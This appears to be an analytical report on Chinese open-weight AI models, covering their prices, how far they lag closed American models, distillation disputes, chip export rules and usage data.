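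In June, however, DeepSeek charged a third or less of what American hosts did, which might reflect a subsidy, a deliberate loss, or much better engineering. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that running the model on Nvidia's H200, an older chip, costs about $0.92 to $1.11 per million tokens. DeepSeek's June price averaged about $0.48 at eight input tokens per output token, the mix in one of SemiAnalysis' standard tests. One analyst whom Zieminski cites read the May price cut as an efficiency gain passed on to customers. The price increase three months later makes that explanation less convincing, though a chip shortage may have caused the increase. If DeepSeek did sell at a loss, its hedge fund owner is at least as likely as the state to have covered it.

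Prices for other models show the same pattern. DeepInfra sells Kimi K3 for 5% less than Moonshot does (DeepInfra, 2026), while the American hosts Fireworks and Together charge exactly Moonshot's price (modelcompare.dev, *Kimi K3*). Alibaba charges more than three times as much for its own 27-billion-parameter Qwen as DeepInfra does. In October two outside hosts, Morph and InferenceNet, were selling DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash below DeepSeek's off-peak rates for both input and output (*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

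DeepSeek has a clearer advantage on long jobs. An AI agent repeatedly sends the same instructions and files to the model, and a host can store its processing of that text and charge much less to reuse it. In November DeepSeek charged $0.044 per million stored tokens at peak hours, while DeepInfra charged $0.10 and Baseten, another American host, $0.132. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the average task cost $1.77 from DeepSeek, $2.20 from DigitalOcean, $2.98 from DeepInfra and $4.95 from Baseten. Storage explains much of the spread. The European host Nebius charged about the same per token as DeepSeek, but in mid-November it reused stored processing for only 55% of the repeated text, and its cost per task was $13.43. For reasons unrelated to electricity prices, that cost had fallen to $1.85 by the next test.

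Host prices are an imperfect measure of the cost of running a model. Some American hosts may be selling at a loss to win customers, since they are young companies with investors of their own. DeepInfra, for example, recently raised $107 million. Other hosts seem to copy the developer's prices. Five of the seven outside hosts in DeepInfra's comparison charged exactly DeepSeek's peak price for input and output. Large hosts may also pay Moonshot under the terms they negotiate, which could keep the price of Kimi K3 above the cost of running it.

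The test's larger limitation is that hosts get the weights for free, so their prices cover chips, power, staff and profit but not training, which the developer has already paid for. The test therefore shows that Chinese support for running models is a minor reason for their low price today, but it cannot show whether state support helped create them. The evidence on that question is thinner. It points to little direct support for DeepSeek, some state investment in Z.ai, and substantial indirect help to all developers through universities and public research.

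### Why the solar pattern does not repeat

A solar manufacturer has to buy silicon and glass for every panel, so a government that covers part of the production cost pays more as sales grow, and learning-by-doing then lowers the cost of each panel. An AI developer pays to train a model once and can copy it for almost nothing, so a state subsidy for training is a fixed sum however many people use the model. A $100 million grant comes to $10 per million tokens if users generate 10 trillion tokens, and to 10 cents per million if they generate 1,000 trillion.

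A modest amount of government support can thus reach users all over the world, and it does not need to grow as the number of users does. The support is also harder to counter with duties, because the World Trade Organization's subsidy rules cover trade in goods, as Rhodium Group points out, and a company in Ohio that downloads V4 Pro and runs it on American chips has not imported any.

Open weights make it difficult to earn back the cost of training, because any host can undercut the developer's price. Chinese developers instead hope that free models will lead users to their paid services, but Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether this will work in the long term. Until it does, investors, a parent company or the state has to pay for the next model. If Chinese state support ended, American hosts could keep selling already published models at the same price, but some developers might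 have to stop publishing new ones or start charging hosts for them.

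## How far behind the followers are, and how they keep up

The best Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind the best American closed ones, which matters because low prices would win few customers for models that were years out of date. The Chinese developers have kept this close with far less computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with more computing power can run more experiments, train bigger models and serve more users. Followers make up part of the difference by using what the leaders have already worked out.

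### What a follower doesn't have to discover

Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for followers to reproduce it. When Google's DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 program could predict the shapes of proteins, it released only a rough description of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which was less accurate but took about half as much computing to train. The same thing happened after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in 2024. Several companies had their own within months. Epoch AI's rough guess is that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth of the computing that o1 did. Leaders can also copy quickly. Epoch AI has heard, second-hand, that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks.

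Published research helps everyone who reads it. DeepSeek has described ways to cut the memory a model needs and to make training by trial and error more efficient, and OpenAI and Google can adopt them as easily as Moonshot can. Papers also leave a lot out. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy published methods.

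Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as engineers from China's telecom joint ventures did. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral. But hiring probably favors the leaders overall. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

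A follower can also start from another company's open weights. DeepSeek made a set of small reasoning models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from R1. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, American developers now have at least as much to gain from this as Chinese ones do.

Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas and new hires can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, because leaders benefit from both too. Training also takes time, so a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

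### How distillation works

Distillation helps the follower more than the leader. The developer sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model, the "teacher," and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The teacher's answers replace examples that the developer would otherwise have to buy from experts or find through long trial and error. In the original technique, the weaker model learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model normally see little more than the finished text, so what people now call distillation is a cruder version.

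Distilling a model doesn't take much data. By Epoch AI's count, 800,000 worked examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, are enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many.

How well distillation works depends on the size of the student model. R1 answers 71.5% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After training on R1's answers, the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scored 62.1% and the 1.5-billion-weight version scored 33.8%. On school competition mathematics, even the smallest version reached 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. Narrow skills seem to transfer better than broad knowledge. Distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding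 at practice tasks, so followers still need those tasks and the computing power to train on them.

Epoch AI's best guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. If it went three times further, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still be at a more than threefold disadvantage.

### The dispute over distillation

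In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

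American companies restrict access from China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers called "transfer stations," which hide the origin of requests. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one. The agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual account activity, share what they find, and make their answers to suspected distillers subtly worse.

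Some details of the advisory don't fit the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time, so its answers could probably have shaped only the last stages of K3's training.

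China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The agencies themselves call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique." They object mainly that the Chinese companies got access by evading regional limits and breaking terms of use, which the ministry's defense of the technique does not address.

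The share of China's progress that comes from distillation is harder to determine. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that it contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, if anything. He credits Moonshot with doing the known things well, including data, algorithms and practice environments. His *GLM-5.3* gives a similar explanation for Z.ai, which was founded in 2019 and released a 130-billion-weight model in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital thinks, in *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, that distillation doesn't explain all of China's lead in open models, but shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a nearly leading one.

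People involved also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better. A severalfold saving is large, but a company needs skilled researchers and a strong model of its own to make use of it.

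### Measuring the lag

The usual measure of the lag is the time since a closed model first did as well on the same tests as today's best open-weight model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach today's best model. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, and it could be much longer if the follower runs short of chips.

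*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the backward-looking gap with an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. The first table shows how far behind some leading open-weight models were on the day their developers published the weights.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
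| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was about six months behind the best closed models.

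Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in a month, although the model hadn't changed. Each day without a better open-weight model adds a day to the lag, which drops when one is released. A lag measured on release day will therefore look shorter than one measured a few weeks later.

Epoch AI avoids that problem by calculating the lag for every day in a period and taking the average. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the average lag was four months on its own index, which combines many tests. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

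That calculation depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI says an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one if, given the uncertainty in their scores, there is a reasonable chance that it is as good. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag becomes six months.

### Why cybersecurity looks different

Open-weight models are further behind in finding and exploiting security flaws than in general ability. In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate:

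| Model | Released | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | By mid-September 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, limited release) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October 2026 | 171 |

Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so small differences mean little.

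In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On one of the networks, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute is less sure of the network result because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall there because it loses track of a long job rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

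AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates differ partly because AISI measured from the open-weight model's release, while Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, at least a month after GLM-5.3 came out.

Cyber results also show that a strong overall score can mislead. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivaled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% in British and American government cyber tests, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had also found GLM-5.2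 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Open-weight developers may tune their models to well-known public tests, which would inflate their scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open-weight models may have even more trouble with practical work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own offices, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, the kind closed models handled best. On photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

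### Whether the lag has shrunk

Open-weight models closed much of the gap with closed models in 2023 and 2024. On a combined score from SemiAnalysis that sets the best result of each period to 100, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, though OpenAI had already released o1.

Since then, the gap in general ability has not steadily widened or narrowed. Epoch AI's average gap was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In cybersecurity, AISI's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show whether that trend reversed, because the two groups use different tests.

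People who extended the 2024 trend in a straight line expected the gap to narrow more than it did. Dborin used a chart of the shrinking gap to choose the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date.

The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. If closed models start improving faster, a follower that stays four months behind falls further behind in what its model can do.

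### Chips as a brake

Followers have the most trouble copying the leaders' advantage in computing power. The United States has received 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have got around American limits on chip exports by renting time on chips in other countries, and they may also use smuggled chips.

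A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. If it loses overseas access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but may now need until early 2027 or later, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026).

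Releasing models less often increases a company's average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as before. Suppose a company's models are two months behind on release and the frontier advances steadily. With six months between releases, its best model is between two and eight months behind, or five on average. With a year between releases, it is between two and 14 months behind, or eight on average. That average is close to the lag of up to nine months that *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of. The actual effect would depend on whether other Chinese developers released models in between.

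It is too early to tell what effect the rule has had. The reports rest on anonymous sources, and GLM-5.5 may already have been running late when the rule took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to both measures, and their effects can't yet be separated. A block on distillation alone would have shown how much Chinese developers relied on it.

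The two measures also depend on each other. Distillation saves computing, so it is worth more to a follower when chips are scarce. Reuters notes that the spread of distillation could therefore weaken the chip controls.

Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because China will need time to make enough good chips of its own. It quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said in early 2026 that the gap may be widening.

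### Which way a release restriction pushes

Restricting a model's weights does little to slow distillation, because developers can still collect the model's answers from the hosted service, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have left open. Withholding American open weights would also deprive leading Chinese developers of little, since Chinese models of equal or greater strength are already public.

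Restricting access to a model does keep competitors from distilling it. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of distillation, since a leading company could keep its strongest model for itself or for chosen customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which provides a rough test of how much withholding a model slows competitors. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, reported that comparable models had arrived. It gave GLM-5.3 as the example because that model can also build complete cyberattack programs by itself. Epoch AI's index still had GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview in October. On either account the delay was around half a year, about the normal lag in cybersecurity, so withholding Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have added much delay.

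One reason may be that Anthropic was the only company to hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and it scored only three points below Mythos Preview on the cyber index. The American agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. When only one company withholds a model, followers can learn from the next best one on sale. Competitors also learned from Anthropic's announcement that a model with these capabilities was possible.

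OpenAI and Anthropic now block suspected distillers, which cuts followers off from the models whose outputs they train on while leaving those models available to other customers. This should lose the companies much less business than withholding a model from everyone, although they will sometimes block or degrade service to a legitimate user by mistake.

A restriction could help followers mainly by sending them customers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that the long-term gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue brings further investment. Z.ai, which spends more than twice its revenue on research, would benefit from more paying users, but it gains little from someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on an American server. Lambert also thinks closed companies may come to dominate some tasks by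 training directly on feedback from their users, which a developer can't do with copies it doesn't host.

Extra revenue also helps a follower only if the follower can spend it on computing power. If the November rule holds, a Chinese developer that gains customers from an American restriction could lack the chips to serve them, let alone to train a better model. Researchers are less likely to move, because they choose American companies for pay and prestige, and a company that withholds a model can still offer both.

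A leading company can still use a model it withholds. Epoch AI expects companies with the best models to use them increasingly to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing stays the same. The lag measurements wouldn't show this, because Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public test results. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, the published lag would shrink even if their technical lead were growing.

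## Who uses Chinese open-weight models, and whether they can leave

Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American models by some measures of use, while American companies still dominate by others. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. The marketplace OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens its customers use. Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to American companies, tracks what those companies buy. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, analyzes estimated visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries.

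The table gives the newest comparison of the two countries on each measure.

| Measure | Chinese | American | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face since late 2023 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | To March 2026 |
| Share of OpenRouter tokens, ten most-used models only | 57.6% | 9% | Nov. 30–Dec. 6, 2026 |
| Share of OpenRouter requests, four developers from each country | 43.9% | 46.9% | Same week |
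| Share of US businesses that pay | 3.6% (platforms that offer many models, including Chinese ones) | 43.8% (Anthropic), 39.8% (OpenAI) | August 2026 |
| Share of visits to chatbot websites | About 6% | About 93% | August 2025 |

### Downloads

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. European models are far behind, with 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family has 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of the Chinese total and nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama.

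Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files. Automated tests that fetch a model every hour generate thousands of downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and serves it to all its staff generates one. Small models are cheap to run and common in automated tests, so models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about 75% of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models drew about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Few of those downloads replaced a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT. DeepSeek is stronger among the largest models, with 47% of downloads of those above 250 billion weights.

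Later figures are higher. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion agency, cites an August report by Hugging Face. According to that report, Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion across all platforms. CCPIT describes that as a cumulative total, but Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) says it covers six months. Hugging Face's totals aren't comparable with Lambert and Brand's, which cover only selected language models.

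### Tokens, requests and money on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's token counts measure use more directly. In the first half of 2025, American companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models. From February 8, 2026, the share was above 30% every week and reached as high as 46%, according to Quartz's summary of CNBC reporting. *Nearly 60%, Triple the Start of the Year*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, puts the share at about 58% in July, after a brief 63% in the first week of that month. The share passed 30% four months before Anthropic switched off two models in June, so the shutdown cannot explain the early rise.

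Chinese models have also been the most used among OpenRouter's customers worldwide. In the last full week of November, seven Chinese models in the top ten processed 65.8% of the platform's tokens and three American models processed 7.3%, according to *DeepSeek Sets a New Record* (Liu, 2026). One DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 100 trillion tokens, more than the other nine together. A year earlier, the whole platform processed about 6 trillion tokens a week, and none of the nine models OpenRouter listed was Chinese. The November shares cover only the ten most-used models. In the first week of December, models outside the top ten processed a third of the tokens, and the published totals do not sort those by country.

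Chinese models have a smaller share of requests than of tokens. China National Radio's *Chinese Models Lead Usage for 32nd Straight Week* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests in the first week of December. DeepSeek received 30.6% of them, OpenAI 21.4% and Google 17.6%. DeepSeek's two leading models processed 42.2% of the tokens, which works out to about 40,000 tokens per DeepSeek request, compared with about 24,000 for other requests. An AI agent that repeatedly sends a long file to a cheap model uses a very large number of tokens with few people involved.

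The gap changes again when measured by spending. Coding accounts for 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter, and by Liu's count, seven of the ten models that customers spend the most on for coding are foreign. The prices in the earlier table explain how this can happen. At list prices, leaving aside output and discounts for repeated text, 10 trillion input tokens on the American model Claude Opus 5 would cost $50 million, more than three times the $15 million that 100 trillion would cost on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

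OpenRouter's figures also cover only part of the market. They leave out model developers' own paid services, the big cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and has little need for a marketplace, so OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try a new model.

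### What American businesses pay for

Ramp's data cover a broader group of companies. Ramp counts how many of its customers pay for model-serving platforms such as OpenRouter, which offer hundreds of models, including Chinese ones, through one account. The share of AI-buying businesses that use these platforms rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. It reached 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), and 6.4% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

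Ramp thinks true use of open-weight models is lower, because these platforms sell closed models too. But the measure could instead be too low, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers pays no platform.

The 6.4% are unusually heavy users. In June, the median company on a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business. This largely explains why Ramp's figures differ from OpenRouter's, because a small group of heavy users can send most of their tokens to Chinese models while most businesses have never tried one.

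In June, 96.4% of these companies also paid Anthropic, OpenAI or both, with 93.2% paying Anthropic and 85.8% paying OpenAI. Ramp concludes that open-weight and Chinese models do not appear to be replacing American ones, but its figures do not measure how much work has moved. A company that sends 90% of its work to DeepSeek and keeps one Claude subscription counts the same as a company that tried DeepSeek once. Axios describes businesses using cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and expensive ones for their hardest problems.

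In mid-2026 the American startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to Quartz. Lindy switched because of price, not because of a restriction.

Chinese models may also cost American companies revenue without taking their customers. In its letter on June's data, Ramp treated the absence of broad price cuts as a sign that American developers were not losing much business. But its letter on August's data reports a series of price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The average price that businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to $0.68. Ramp credits cheaper American models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series, for much of the growth in use, and does not think open-weight models are behind the trend. Still, if a company cuts its prices to keep customers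 from leaving, a count of departures would understate the effect of the competition.

### Use in other countries

Wang and Siler-Evans have the best evidence on ordinary users outside the United States, though their data ends in August 2025. They tracked visits to seven American and 13 Chinese chatbot websites. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in two months. Visits to American sites kept growing, so DeepSeek seems to have attracted new use more than it drew existing use away from them. By August the Chinese share had fallen to about 6%.

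Chinese sites' share of visits varied widely by country, exceeding 20% in 11 countries and 10% in 30. In Yemen it rose from 5.1% in 2024 to 35.3% in 2025, and in the United States it rose from 0.4% to 4.4%. Gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. After R1's release, the Chinese share tended to be higher where income per person was lower, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.25. Income accounts for about 6% of the variation between countries.

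Price probably matters less to these users than to businesses, because every major chatbot has a free version and about 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Wang and Siler-Evans also doubt that languages or diplomacy explain the pattern. They think lower quality had limited the use of Chinese models, and that users in all 135 countries tried them once DeepSeek narrowed the gap.

Web traffic leaves out mobile apps, software that calls a model directly, and copies that people run on their own machines. Leaving out those copies mainly undercounts Chinese models, because most leading American models are closed. Even in a country where many people use American chatbots, local companies could be building their products on Qwen.

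### What changing models costs

Developers who rent a model through OpenRouter can switch to another by changing the model name in their software. In practice, they also have to rewrite some of their prompts and check that the new model works as well as the old one.

Even this small cost can keep a small customer from switching. The company in the earlier price comparison pays DeepInfra $273 a month to run V4 Pro. OpenAI's Luna, which scores about the same in tests, would cost $66 for the same work. If changing models takes $10,000 of an engineer's time, the company would need four years to recover that, so it will probably stay. A company with 100 times as much work would save $20,700 a month and recover the cost in about two weeks.

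Switching models pays for itself sooner when the price gap is wide. Moving the small company's work from Claude Fable 5.2 to V4 Pro saves more than $2,100 a month and pays for itself in five months. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to leave an expensive American model for a cheap Chinese one than to leave the Chinese model for one that is only slightly cheaper. To win those customers back, an American company has to offer something much better or much cheaper.

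Switching models is harder after fine-tuning, which means training a published model further on one's own examples. Fine-tuning changes only that model's weights, so a company that switches has to repeat the training, test the result and possibly rent a good deal of computing power. It loses much less if it has kept its examples and tests, which work with any model.

According to the report that Constellation Research quotes, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives (Hugging Face's term for fine-tuned and adapted versions) by August 2026, about 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models. Developers had added 180 to 210 a day throughout the year, even in months without a major Qwen release. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. The American coding company Cursor, for example, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects'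 *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

### Sharma's argument about the telecom comparison

Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, argues that the Huawei comparison applies to what Chinese companies sell alongside a model's weight file, including chips, cloud services, training and later versions of the model. In Sharma's view, people in Washington wrongly apply it to the file itself, which the customer keeps and no supplier can switch off.

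Customers get the AI models for free and pay for cloud computing and other services, whereas telecom customers bought expensive equipment with nearly free credit. Alibaba is spending roughly $17 billion a year on new infrastructure, which its cloud's AI revenue helps justify. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it, and it has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Z.ai sells what it calls sovereign AI agents to governments that take part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas infrastructure.

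Sharma's main example is Malaysia, whose government announced a "sovereign" (nationally controlled) AI system in 2025 that ran a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. It retracted the announcement within a day, amid American pressure. Malaysia could have kept the model's weights whatever happened, but it would have relied on Huawei for more chips and support.

The episode shows what a bundle looks like but provides little evidence about whether customers can leave one, since Malaysia pulled out before it had come to depend on the system. It is better evidence of American influence, because Washington affected a foreign government's choice of a Chinese supplier without withholding any American model.

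Chinese models are still only loosely tied to Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its next major model running on the day it launched in spring 2026. But engineers can adapt a Chinese model to American chips in days, as Sharma acknowledges, and the American companies that host DeepSeek's V4 Pro do not need Chinese hardware. African governments that want their own AI systems rely heavily on American clouds and grants. Chinese developers are also short of chips, which probably limits how many Huawei can export.

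Alibaba's hold on Qwen users is similarly limited. Customers can get the same model elsewhere, sometimes for much less. Those who have moved their databases and other software to Alibaba Cloud would find it harder to leave, as they would with Amazon or Microsoft.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can keep some control through the license. A customer who rents Kimi K3 from a large host has no copy of the weights, so a dispute over the host's separate agreement with Moonshot could interrupt the service or raise its price. Customers with enough chips could run their own copies, but K3 is too large for most customers to do this. Moonshot's revenue from selling access has reportedly tripled since it released the model. American developers use similar terms. Meta's Llama license, for example, also restricts some commercial use.

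None of the usage measures records which chips or cloud a model runs on, so they cannot show how common these bundles are. Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to look closely at how people deploy Chinese models. The published evidence on deployment is mostly individual cases like Malaysia's.

### Users who did change

Developers have changed their preferred open-weight model several times. Lambert and Brand measured which models people chose as the base for new derivatives. France's Mistral had 57% in December 2023, America's Meta peaked at 44% in August 2024, and China's Qwen reached 69% in February 2026, when Meta had 11%. Mistral and Meta each lost the lead within roughly a year of gaining it. Qwen has held it longer, and its share was still growing in early 2026.

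These figures describe new projects. They don't show how many companies switched models in an existing product, and some evidence suggests that many did not. According to Interconnects, Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models at the end of 2025, although Meta had stopped updating them, and Qwen's lead would probably take a year or more to undo. But a user who stays with an old Llama model does not depend on Meta, since Meta can't take the model back or charge more for it.

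Users of hosted models switch much faster. Among the ten most-used open-weight models on OpenRouter, Meta's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, while Xiaomi's rose from zero to 27.2% in about a month. Tencent's Hy4 flash, released on November 16, 2026, was OpenRouter's second most-used model by the end of the month. Use of Hy4 flash fell 65% in the week to December 7, while use of Claude Opus 5.5 rose 46%, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

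China's chatbots lost half their share of web visits between February and August 2025, which shows that customers could leave them as easily as they had arrived.

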